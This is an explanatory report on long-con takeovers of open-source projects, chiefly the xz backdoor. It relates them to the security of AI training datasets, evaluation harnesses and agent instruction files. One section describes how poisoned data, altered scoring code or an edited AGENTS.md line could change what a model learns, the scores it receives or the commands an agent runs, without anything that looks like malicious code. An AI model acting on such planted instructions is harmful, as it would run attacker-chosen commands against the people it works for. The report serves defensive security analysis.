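# Long-Con Takeovers of Open-Source Maintainers and the Security of AI Pipelines

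## How shared software and AI artifacts are maintained

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites estimates that 90% of modern applications contain some. A project's maintainers are the people with authority to accept changes and publish releases. People usually earn that authority by doing good work in public, not by formal appointment. In a long con, someone exploits this custom by doing useful work on a project for a long time, earning legitimate authority over it, and then abusing that authority. The best-known example is the xz case of 2024, in which a volunteer's trusted helper shipped a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only under conditions its author chose) in a widely used compression library.

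AI developers depend on shared software, and they also share training datasets, programs that score models, and files of written instructions for AI agents. Whether a long con could work on these artifacts depends a good deal on who maintains them and what a reviewer can see when they change. This section starts with ordinary software because its maintenance routines are older and researchers have studied them more closely.

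### One change, from proposal to adoption

Suppose a programmer outside a project finds a fault in a small library and writes a fix. Outsiders lack commit access, which is permission to change the project's files without another person's approval. The programmer therefore copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can read, discuss, accept or refuse. On GitHub, which hosts much of this work, the pull request page shows the lines removed and added, with a discussion underneath and a button for merging the change. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, point out that this single page lets reviewers inspect the change, records the reasons for it and who proposed and approved it, and lets people without commit access contribute.

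AI coding agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to GitHub figures that Treude and Baltes cite, and some projects have responded by restricting who may propose code. The web browser Ladybird now takes code changes only from its own maintainers. The terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes a vouching rule under which newcomers need a maintainer to vouch for them only once, and may then keep submitting. Such a rule keeps out large numbers of strangers but does much less to stop a patient person who is willing to earn a maintainer's trust first.

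One or more maintainers then review the proposed lines, looking for defects and checking that the change fits the project's design and conventions. They also consider who sent it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the contributor's reputation and past dealings with the community among the things that affect acceptance. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it has drawbacks. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARMS* that maintainers can judge whether a change is correct but find its security implications much harder to judge, and that manual review often favors people the maintainers already know. Online reputation also attaches to accounts, and one person can open several. A sockpuppet is a false identity used to make one party look like several independent people, for instance by making the same request on a mailing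 list under different names.

If the reviewers are satisfied, someone with commit access merges the change. Who does this varies widely, and few projects write it down. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) searched 8,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub for a governance file and found a non-empty one in only 54 (0.67%). They looked only for files with "governance" in the name, so they will have missed rules kept elsewhere. In the files they found, the same title could mean different things. In one project a "maintainer" might review code, manage releases, sort bug reports and represent the community, while another project would split those duties among several people. Committers on the backup tool kopia can change the project directly and have their work reviewed afterwards.

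*Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes how Mathlib, a large shared library of computer-checked mathematics, has a group of reviewers between ordinary contributors and maintainers. A reviewer can recommend a pull request, but a maintainer makes the final decision, and a program then merges the approved request. In the year before the paper, a reviewer had approved about one in three merged pull requests before the maintainers did. A small library with only one maintainer has nobody to do this intermediate review.

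Projects also differ in how they grant commit access. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes two customs. In the early days of npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, maintainers shared access freely, and a popular 2013 blog post by the developer Felix Geisendörfer recommended giving it to anybody who sent a pull request. Debian, one of the oldest projects still active, asks candidates to read a manual, find a mentor and meet a maintainer in person who can vouch for their identity. An attacker hardly needs a long con under the first custom, since a single useful change may be enough to gain access. Debian's process makes a long con slower and requires the attacker to meet a maintainer in person, though a patient attacker might still get through.

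After the fix is merged, a maintainer has to publish a release before it reaches users. Users download the release archive, a package of files that can differ from the public source history. Przymus and Durieux describe such differences as normal, because the tools that prepare a release change what goes into it. A person who has read every pull request has therefore still not read the release. The authority to publish matters at least as much as the authority to merge, and in a small project the same person usually has both.

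The last step, adoption, involves the least human judgment. When a project builds on a library, the library becomes one of its dependencies. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (2026) notes that the library usually has dependencies of its own, so a chain forms. Developers at one end of the chain may never have heard of the library at the other. They decide in principle when to take a new version, but many let their tools fetch updates automatically, and they could hardly read every update. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* puts the expected traffic of public package registries in 2026 at over 10 trillion downloads.

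*I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021), a study of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, counts the maintainers whose code each package depends on. The count matters because an attacker in control of any one of their accounts could pass off malware as an update. For the 10,000 most popular packages, the average had reached 49 maintainers by 2019, and the paper treats anything above 20 as a critical security concern. Even a company that chooses its own dependencies carefully can therefore rely on dozens of people it had no say in choosing, although these numbers are old and measure exposure rather than attacks.

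### Why so much rests on one or two people

Many open-source maintainers work alone. Open Source Security (2025), a site on software security, found that about 7 million of the 11.8 million open-source projects in one catalog had a single maintainer. The catalog had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known count had only one.

Many single-maintainer packages are widely used. About half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads in a month had one maintainer. The share was lower only among the ten packages with more than a billion downloads, one of which had a sole maintainer. The same person often maintains several packages. About 900,000 people maintain the more than 4 million single-person projects on npm.

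Most of this work is unpaid. In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them. Grams (2024) reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as the year before, and that 44% of all respondents were unpaid but wanted to be paid. Among unpaid maintainers, 61% worked alone, compared with 26% of paid ones. Grams notes that money may help a project attract a second maintainer, or larger projects may find it easier to attract both money and people. Tidelift has an interest in the subject, and people who answer such surveys are not a random sample. But the registry counts, which do not rely on survey answers, show the same pattern of people working alone.

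SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software from tampering, was going to require that two people review every change. Grams notes that version 1.0 dropped the requirement because so many projects have only one maintainer.

Meanwhile, maintainers' workload has grown. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at a time, many of them from AI agents. He speaks of two to eight hours of unplanned work for a maintainer. A tired volunteer has good reason to welcome a competent stranger who offers to help, and because nearly all such strangers are sincere, it is hard to defend against the rare one who is not.

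### Three artifacts that AI developers share

A model learns from the examples in its training dataset, and altering even a small number of them can affect the result. The group that built a dataset usually maintains it. Jasper Research, for example, hosts MONET, a large set of images with text, on the sharing site Hugging Face. Outsiders may contribute, but *MONET* (2026) states that there is no formal validation process for community contributions. The maintainers review only significant derivative datasets whose creators want a link from the main page. The team behind the German Commons, a collection of openly licensed German text, reviews contributions, and *The German Commons* (2025) promises versioned releases with detailed changelogs.

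A changelog only summarizes an update, and the data behind it is too large to read. The German Commons holds 154 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need nearly a thousand years to finish it. A reviewer of a large update has to rely on summaries, samples and automated filters.

An evaluation harness is the software that runs a model on test tasks and computes its score. Developers use such scores to compare models, so a fault in a widely used harness affects many comparisons at once. (Some researchers also use "harness" for the software around an agent that gives it tools and manages its steps. That software affects scores as well: *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.9% on a programming benchmark with one such setup and 55.4% with another. But it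 is not the program that does the scoring.)

Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests for language models, shows how the upkeep of such software can change hands. The UK government's AI Security Institute started it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports that it held more than 70 evaluations from community contributors eight months after publication. A London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains it and, according to the nonprofit's *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, takes pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance. It has also stopped accepting code for new evaluations. People who have built one add it to a register instead, according to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. A reviewer can read every line of a change to the test harness,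 but it is harder to tell how the change affects scores without rerunning the tests.

Agent instructions are text files, skills or system prompts that an AI agent loads and treats as guidance. A skill is a reusable set of directions for one kind of task, and a system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of the user's requests. The best-studied kind of agent instructions is the file that software projects keep for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The project's maintainers normally maintain this file too, while a skill or system prompt may come from a company or a stranger.

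*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects. Coding tools load these files at the start of a session. Developers edit them often, mostly by adding a little at a time, and the median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words. A reviewer therefore usually sees a few lines of plain English, such as a reminder to write tests for every change, which are easy to read and easy to approve without scrutiny.

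Agents do not always follow these files. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues wrote small programs to check 2,053 instructions against the code that agents had produced. Average compliance was 59.8%, but the median was 100%, because agents tended to follow an instruction either consistently or not at all. These figures are rough, since a spot check found that only 71% of the checking programs tested the instruction properly. In more controlled trials, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents generally used the tools a file recommended and ran more tests when a file was present. An edited line therefore has a fair chance of changing what an agent does.

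### Running code and changing behavior

A harmful change to any of these artifacts can run malicious code or alter behavior, and the two need different defenses.

Malicious code, such as the xz backdoor, is the familiar danger. It does harm on the machines that run it, for example by stealing passwords or letting an intruder in. It may be very well hidden, but a scanner or an alert engineer might still find it because it makes a program do something it should not.

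A change can cause harm without containing malicious code. Altered training examples change what a model learns, an altered instruction file changes what an agent does, and an altered scoring rule changes the score people take as a measure of a model's ability. The computer processes the data, text or arithmetic as usual, so to notice the harm, someone has to know how the model would otherwise have behaved or what the score should have been.

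Evaluation scores can be quietly wrong because of ordinary bugs, without any malicious code. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) describes a 3,700-line harness with one part in Python and another in Go. The two parts interpreted the same value differently, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) reports that LM Eval, a widely used harness, gave a fairly small model near-perfect scores on a whole group of summarization tasks. The paper also warns that a change in an outside dataset or package can silently break a harness that relies on it. These cases are not evidence that anyone has caused such errors on purpose.

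Some artifacts allow both kinds of change. A harness is software, so an edit to it could attack the computer that runs it or only distort the score. A dataset mostly affects behavior, but it may come with a loading script, which is a program like any other. Agent instructions are the hardest to classify, because coding agents can run commands. One of the harmless edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce adds a single word to a project's setup command, and an agent that follows the file will then run the changed command. Because the file is only text, a scanner that searches it for malicious code could find nothing wrong, even if an edit had led the agent to fetch and run a harmful program from somewhere else.

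## The xz backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils, or xz for short, is a set of free compression tools. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. Linux distributions, which assemble separate programs into a complete operating system, came to rely on xz, and its library, liblzma, was installed on almost every Linux machine. Yet the project's chat channel had only about ten active members. Przymus and Durieux think this combination of wide use and little attention helped make xz an appealing target.

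### A helpful stranger

A contributor calling themselves Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, adding a small settings file for text editors. A month later Tan sent a fix for an apparent obstacle to reproducible builds, which let anyone produce an identical file from the public source. In research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox found nothing wrong with these early patches, even in hindsight. Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judged that Tan did this reasonably well even where the code was complicated. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky on its site Securelist, dates the GitHub account behind the name to January 2021 and reports that it also contributed to several other projects.

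Collin merged his first change from Tan on 7 February 2022. In late April a second stranger, "Jigar Kumar", began complaining that patches sat on the mailing list for years and that one of Tan's was making no progress. By then Collin had accepted four of Tan's patches. On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized the same day for being slow. He wrote that Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role, and that something had to change because he could not keep up.

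The tone got worse in June. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June, adding that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mainly because of long-term mental health problems, and reminded the list that he was unpaid. On 14 June Kumar accused him of choking the project. A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health but suggested he give up either the main version or the Java one, because "the community desires more". Kumar then publicly asked Tan why Tan could not simply commit the patch. On 29 June Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

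Securelist counts only six chiding messages from Kumar and one especially forceful one from Ens. Cox thinks the pressure worked, and Collin did give way while it was going on. But he had raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived. He also had good reasons to want help, since he was behind on his email and unwell, and Tan was doing useful work. The messages may only have hurried a handover he was already considering. The mailing list was also busier than usual. Przymus and Durieux count eight new names on it in this phase, added to 29 earlier ones, and six of the eight never appeared in any other phase. Only two of the newcomers pressed Collin to do more, and Przymus and Durieux do not treat the rest as fakes.

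### Taking over the routine work

Tan took on more of the maintainer's work from the autumn of 2022. On 27 September, Tan told the mailing list what the next major release would contain. On 30 November, Collin redirected bug reports from his own address to one that reached them both, and named Tan as a maintainer in the project's documentation. The project moved to GitHub in December. According to Przymus and Durieux, Tan created the organization and the repository there, and so owned them. On 30 December, Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the first clear evidence of commit access.

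Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, checked these dates against both GitHub and the project's own history. Tan first merged a pull request without anyone else's review in December 2022, about ten months after starting to contribute, and did so 24 times in all. Tan's rise would not have looked very strange to anyone watching at the time. Nealon ran the same search on 19 comparable projects and found that a newcomer at one had reached that point after two months and had merged 43 unreviewed pull requests. That person had become the main maintainer after meeting the previous one face to face, and Nealon found nothing suspicious about them.

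Tan then took control of releases. Collin built his last release before the attack on 11 January 2023, and Tan built version 5.4.2 on 18 March. Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to December 2022, so the handover may have been less clear-cut than Cox's dates suggest. Two days after releasing 5.4.2, Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software, so that it sent xz bug reports to Tan. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub too. According to Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, he alone kept access to the older site and repository at tukaani.org, and the project was able to fall back on these after the attack.

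To trace Tan's activity, Przymus and Durieux classified 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, partly by hand and partly with software. In 2022 Tan mostly contributed code. In 2023 Tan mostly did maintenance, such as translations, automated tests and the build system, and also announced releases and answered users' questions. Coding picked up again in early 2024. Over the whole period, Tan changed more lines of documentation and translation than of source code. Maintenance of this kind attracts little scrutiny, and whoever takes it over also gets any authority it requires. The researchers could see only public material, and by Collin's account much of Tan's help took place in private.

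They put the length of the attack at 2.6 years, but their own dates, 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, give about two years and five months. They found only eight malicious commits in that period. Collin also counts eight commits that he would have had to drop to remove the malicious files from the project's history. He later reviewed Tan's work commit by commit, and in his notes on Tukaani he approves nearly all of it. He found bugs and clumsy code, and he recalls two changes that Tan kept pushing for until Collin "gave in", but neither did any harm.

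*Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) counts 690 commits under Tan's name, including some copies of the same change on different branches. Eight out of 690 is a little over 1%, so someone who picked ten of Tan's commits at random and understood every line would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of seeing only honest work.

In June 2023 an outside contributor called "Hans Jansen" offered a change to how the library chooses the fastest version of a routine when a program starts. Collin reworked it, Tan merged it, and the backdoor later depended on it. The change was plausible as a speed improvement, and Przymus and Durieux leave open whether it was offered in good faith.

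### Two releases

The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine over a network. The original sshd does not use xz, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs. The modified sshd used systemd's library, which loaded xz's compression library, liblzma, so code hidden in liblzma could run inside sshd. Anyone with the attacker's private key could have run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

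In his notes, Collin dates the first preparatory commit to January 2024. Tan added the hidden code to the repository on 23 February and published version 5.6.0 on 24 February. Debian added it to its development branch two days later. On 27 February, Tan began emailing Richard Jones, a Red Hat engineer, to get the new version into the next Fedora release.

Users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes on the day of the release. Cox attributes these to an ordinary bug in Jansen's change. On 4 March, errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began to appear in Red Hat's distributions. The backdoor caused these errors. Tan responded much as a conscientious maintainer would, and some of the fixes that followed were real, but a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors on 8 March was a decoy. Tan fixed them the next day by replacing the files that held the hidden code and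 publishing version 5.6.1.

Tan may have been in a hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma in this way, which would apparently have defeated the attack, and the project merged the change on 5 March. research!rsc relays a suggestion by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that the attacker knew this was coming and sped up. The proposal came five days after 5.6.0, so it cannot explain that release, but developers had mentioned the idea in late January. Przymus and Durieux offer a different explanation, compatible with the first, that Tan timed the attack to new versions of Red Hat's and Debian's systems.

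### Why people reading the source missed it

The backdoor had two parts, and the larger one was in the public repository, disguised as test data. Testing a compression library requires damaged and unusual files, and xz had kept a directory of them since long before Tan arrived. According to a note in the directory, many of the files were made by hand and had no more readable source. Anyone who opened one would see meaningless bytes, whether or not it was a genuine test file. A reviewer could therefore judge only whether adding another test file made sense, which it usually did.

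Even replacing the files was easy to justify. Tan said on 9 March that the originals contained random data from one machine, and that others could reproduce the new versions more easily.

The smaller part, which activated the rest while the library was being built, existed only in the release archives. It was an altered copy of a standard build file, and because release archives routinely differ from the repository, an extra build file was not suspicious in itself. Someone who read the entire repository would not have found this trigger, and Collin notes that the test files are harmless without it. Finding it in the archive would have meant spotting the alteration among a lot of legitimate build material. Tan had also signed both archives, as the project's release manager was supposed to, so a signature check would have succeeded.

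The test files did not stand out in other ways either. Collin explains in his review notes that the project's test script automatically picks up every file in the directory, so a new file needs no test written specially for it. The lack of such a test was therefore not unusual, although the engineer who discovered the backdoor remarked in his public disclosure that no test in 5.6.0 had used the files.

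Some of the sabotage was in readable source code. In late February, a change disabled one of xz's own security features through what looked like a typo. The project history lists Collin as the committer, and Cox was unsure whether Collin had missed the error or Tan had forged his name. Collin has since reported finding no signs of such forgery anywhere, so he probably committed the change himself and missed the error.

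### Persuading the distributions

Most Linux users get xz from their distribution rather than from the project itself, so Tan needed distribution packagers to adopt the new version quickly. On 25 March 2024, Hans Jansen returned after nine months' absence and asked Debian to take 5.6.1. Within about a day, two more unknown accounts wrote in support. One complained that Valgrind errors were making tests fail and said the new version should fix them. This was quite possibly true, since the backdoor in 5.6.0 had caused such errors.

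According to Securelist, Debian contributor Thorsten Glaser objected to such a large update by someone other than the package's usual maintainer, and asked whether that maintainer was still active and well. The next day, 27 March, one of the new accounts replied that this was no time for a "policy debate", that the maintainer had not updated the package in five years, and that Fedora had fixed the problem weeks before. Debian moved to 5.6.1 that same day. On 28 March, Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

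Tan was still gaining standing in these weeks. On 20 March Collin had proposed listing Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith, but notes that the position would have been useful to an attacker later.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He had noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's development version, and he had also run into Valgrind errors. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a rejected login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. The login was slower because the hidden code did a lot of work whenever sshd started.

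Freund compared slow runs with normal ones and traced the difference to liblzma. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but then he found the same code in the project's own release archives. He reported it privately, Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, and he published his findings on 29 March, just under five weeks after the release of 5.6.0.

Freund's message also considered whether someone had broken into Tan's computer. That would have made the case an account takeover, in which an intruder uses a real maintainer's stolen credentials or machine. Freund thought this less likely because Tan had been active for several weeks and had discussed the supposed fixes on various mailing lists.

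Luck had a lot to do with the discovery, and Freund readily said that he was not a security researcher. But others had seen symptoms too. Valgrind errors had been appearing on Red Hat's systems for more than three weeks, and Tan's explanations seem to have satisfied the people who looked into them. Freund kept investigating until he knew why his logins were slow. He could do that because the software was open to inspection, as a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out in The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024).

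### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Mastronardi (2026) says in *Half a Second*, a book-length account last updated in July 2026, that perhaps nobody ever will. It is well established that the account in Jia Tan's name committed the hidden code, and that Tan built and signed both releases. Almost everything else about the people involved is inference, some of it much stronger than the rest.

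The case that Kumar, Ens and Jansen were sockpuppets is circumstantial but fairly good. Their email addresses followed a similar pattern, with a name and a number at a free provider, and the journalist Brian Krebs, cited by research!rsc, observed that many of the addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. The Intercept found that the encryption keys for the Proton Mail accounts dated from the day of their first posts or a few days earlier, although an account may be older than its key because users can replace keys. Securelist noticed similar spelling and grammar mistakes in messages from Tan, Kumar and Ens. On the day of the disclosure, Jones (2024), the Red Hat engineer whom Tan had lobbied, wrote to Fedora's developers that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were almost certainly not real people's names.

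None of this proves that one party ran all the accounts. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's administrator said the pattern fits sockpuppets but might be coincidence.

Securelist sets out three possibilities. A small team may have run the whole operation for about three years, or one person may have done so using several identities. Or Tan may have been a real contributor who earned the role honestly and whom others manipulated in early 2024, in which case the complaints of 2022 were a coincidence. Under this third possibility, the attack would not have been a long con, since nobody would have been planning to abuse the position while Tan was earning it. Tan made the malicious commits of February and March 2024 at hours that did not match Tan's earlier working pattern, which fits the third possibility, but a rushed attacker or a second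 team member would explain the hours equally well. The third possibility also does not easily explain the behavior of Jansen, who supplied a piece the backdoor needed in June 2023, disappeared, and returned only to promote the finished product. It seems much more likely that a plan was in place by the middle of 2023 at the latest.

Attempts to locate Tan have not succeeded. Git, the system that records a project's history, stores a time zone with each change, or commit, and in April 2024 Colomar found that 676 of Tan's 690 commits carried the offset used in China and several neighboring areas. The other 14 matched eastern Europe and the Middle East, and he speculated that Tan had been visiting an intelligence agency in one particular country. Hess (2024), replying the same day in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, pointed out that Collin had handled many of these commits,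 so they would carry Collin's time zone. Two days later Colomar found that the most recent anomalies also came from Collin's work, called them "a red herring", and concluded that everything Tan did had carried the Chinese offset. Collin's review notes support this explanation, since he recalls that he and Tan sometimes agreed to put one person's work under the other's name. The consistent offset is poor evidence of where Tan was, because a computer records whatever time zone its owner has set.

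Many people suspect that a government was behind the backdoor. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes a sophistication that would "scream nation-state operation". The patience and skill involved make this plausible, but the suspicion so far rests on how the attack looks, not on any trace of who paid for it. In April 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's administrator also thought the attack abnormally sophisticated, but saw no indication of whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible.

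### After the disclosure

The backdoored versions had reached Debian's development and testing branches, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, but few stable systems. As a precaution, Debian stopped building packages and rebuilt its build machines. GitHub suspended both Tan's and Collin's accounts, and restored Collin's on 2 April. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor against a real target.

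Collin removed Tan from the project's email address, reviewed about two years of commits and published clean releases on 29 May 2024. He kept the malicious files in the project's history because they do nothing on their own. A long-standing contributor became the second maintainer, and 322 people interacted with the project after the attack, compared with 19 active developers during its last phase. Collin, who dealt with Tan most closely, has also promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases and what others can learn from it, but he had not finished it as of August 2026.

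Copies of the backdoor remained in circulation after the response. Developers often distribute software as Docker images, which are packaged snapshots of a small system that other people can run or build on. In August 2025, the security company Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* that 12 Debian images on Docker Hub, the main public site for sharing images, still contained the backdoored library. Including images that others had built on these, the total was more than 35. The true number is probably higher, because Binarly looked only at Debian and at repositories it had found by hand, out of nearly 12 million on the site.

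Binarly, which sells software for finding such images, asked Debian's maintainers to remove them. The maintainers left them in place because they thought people should use up-to-date images. Binarly only partly accepted this reasoning, but agreed that the practical danger was limited. To exploit one of these images, an attacker would need the original private key and network access to a running copy with an active ssh server.

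## What makes a takeover a long con

Security writers call almost any attack that works by deceiving a person "social engineering." OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers* groups xz with three JavaScript projects, Axios, Chalk and Debug, because in each of them attackers deceived a maintainer and then published malware. The attackers on the JavaScript projects used deception to steal an account, but xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, knowingly shared his authority with someone who seemed to deserve it. After an account theft, a project can lock the account and discard whatever the thief published, but Collin had to reread about two years of a colleague's work to decide what to keep.

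A takeover is a long con if it has three features. First, someone entitled to grant authority over the project gives it to the attacker, so the attacker does not need to steal a password. Second, the attacker earns that authority by doing work the project can use. Third, while earning the authority, the attacker already intends to abuse it and hides that intent. Earning trust usually takes a long time, but the definition requires no minimum time.

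Intent is the hardest of these to establish, because a con artist's useful work looks like an honest contributor's. Investigators have to infer intent from false identities, or from preparations that make sense only if someone had already planned the attack.

### Three cases that come close

Event-stream is a JavaScript toolkit for handling data piece by piece. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, had 422 packages on npm and had largely stopped working on event-stream, although 3,931 other packages used it. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reconstructs what happened from public records. On 5 August 2018 an account in the name of Antonio Macias published a small, harmless package called flatmap-stream. A GitHub user called right9ctrl then offered to help Tarr and to add the feature that flatmap-stream provided. Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl full rights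 to publish event-stream. He later confirmed that he had no publishing rights left, so he could not withdraw the malicious version when the attack was discovered.

Right9ctrl made a few small improvements to event-stream on 4 and 5 September and added flatmap-stream on 9 September. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream came out containing malicious code, and people who then installed the event-stream release that included flatmap-stream received the code too. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code acted only when developers at one company built Copay, a bitcoin wallet, and it then stole the keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Several released versions of Copay contained the code.

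The attack ended because it had a side effect, an unexpected warning about an outdated function in another package that relied on event-stream. A developer reported the warning on 29 October. Three weeks later a user worked out that an attack might be the cause, and npm removed the code on 26 November, 52 days after its release and after about 8 million downloads.

Tarr gave his authority away voluntarily, but it is less clear that right9ctrl had earned it. *The event-stream vulnerability*, a summary by CNCF TAG Security, a group that advises cloud software projects, says right9ctrl first gained Tarr's trust through a series of meaningful contributions. Snyk dates the small improvements to after the handover. Snyk's account is probably more reliable because it lists individual changes by date, and npm agrees with Snyk that flatmap-stream was added on 9 September, while the CNCF summary gives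 4 September. If so, Tarr handed over a widely used package in return for an offer of help, and the useful work that followed mainly made the new maintainer look normal.

The case for hidden intent is stronger, because flatmap-stream existed before right9ctrl proposed it. Snyk speculates that the attacker got the idea from a 2015 discussion in which Tarr had said he would welcome such a feature. OpenSourceMalware repeats this speculation as fact. Event-stream is best regarded as a borderline long con, because the attacker received real authority but did very little to earn it.

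In April 2024, soon after the xz disclosure, two foundations warned that others might be trying the same thing. The OpenJS Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts JavaScript projects, had received similar emails under different names, with overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. The senders urged it to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", without saying which. They also wanted to become maintainers, although they had done little for the project. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam report in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* that none of the senders got privileged access. The OpenJS team noticed a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects outside the foundation and informed CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

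These senders wanted someone to grant them authority, and if they were attackers they were hiding their purpose, but they skipped the useful work. Jia Tan had been sending patches for more than six months before Collin spoke of a bigger role, so these attempts resemble xz mostly in the pressure from unfamiliar names. The alert identifies neither the projects nor the senders, so outsiders cannot tell a planned attack from some pushy people who wanted a maintainer's title. Its headline calls xz "likely not an isolated incident", but its opening sentence says only that it "may not be". OpenSourceMalware later wrote that the foundations had "confirmed" infiltration attempts and that maintainers caught "some" of them in time, but the alert describes no attempt that succeeded.

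The remaining near case is older and more doubtful. F-Droid is an app store for open-source Android software. *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* (Cimpanu, 2024) reports that in June 2020 a new contributor offered to improve the store's search function, which users had often requested. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* quotes the discussion that followed. For months the contributor kept asking the maintainers to merge the change, and other users joined in. One argued that it did not need to be perfect, only better than what F-Droid had. Hans-Christoph Steiner, a longtime developer of the store, answered that search had been bad since the beginning, "so we have time to get this right". When he was finally able to audit the code, which F-Droid never merged, he found that it allowed SQL injection, a flaw that lets someone pass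 commands to a database inside ordinary text such as a search term.

At the time, Steiner could not tell whether the contributor was malicious or careless. After xz he leaned toward malice, because new accounts had backed the change and the contributor had deleted their own account. The evidence for an attack is fairly weak. The deletion would be most suspicious if it came right after someone found the flaw, as Cimpanu reports. But 404 Media reports that the contributor left as soon as the maintainers tried to review the code, after a long quarrel and an angry message about not coming back, which a frustrated beginner might also do. Cimpanu also reports that some security researchers thought the flaw could be an honest mistake, since this sort of code is easy to get wrong.

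Even if the F-Droid contribution was an attack, the contributor never asked for authority over the project, only for the maintainers to accept a single change. They could still refuse it, and one careful review was enough to stop it. An attacker who completes a long con no longer has to get past the maintainers' review.

### Attacks that stole an account

In July 2025 a maintainer gave an attacker access, but only because he thought he was dealing with a colleague. The package was "is", a small JavaScript utility with about 2.8 million downloads a week. Attackers had been sending npm maintainers phishing emails, which imitate a trusted service to steal passwords, and had probably used one to take over the account of a former owner of the package. That owner then disappeared from the package's list of owners. According to StepSecurity, a security company, the attackers wrote to the current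 maintainers from the hijacked account and blamed npm for the removal. Jordan Harband, one of the maintainers, added the former owner back. *npm 'is' Package Hijacked in Expanding Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko and Gooding, 2025) quotes his explanation afterwards: "Everything seemed normal, so I obliged." The attackers published malware the next morning, and it went unnoticed for six hours.

Harband really did grant authority, so a definition based only on a maintainer's consent would count this as a long con. But the attackers had done nothing to earn that authority. Harband granted it because of the past work of the real former owner, whose identity they had stolen. A phone call to the former owner might have exposed the trick. Calling the person Collin trusted would not have helped him, because that person really had done the work.

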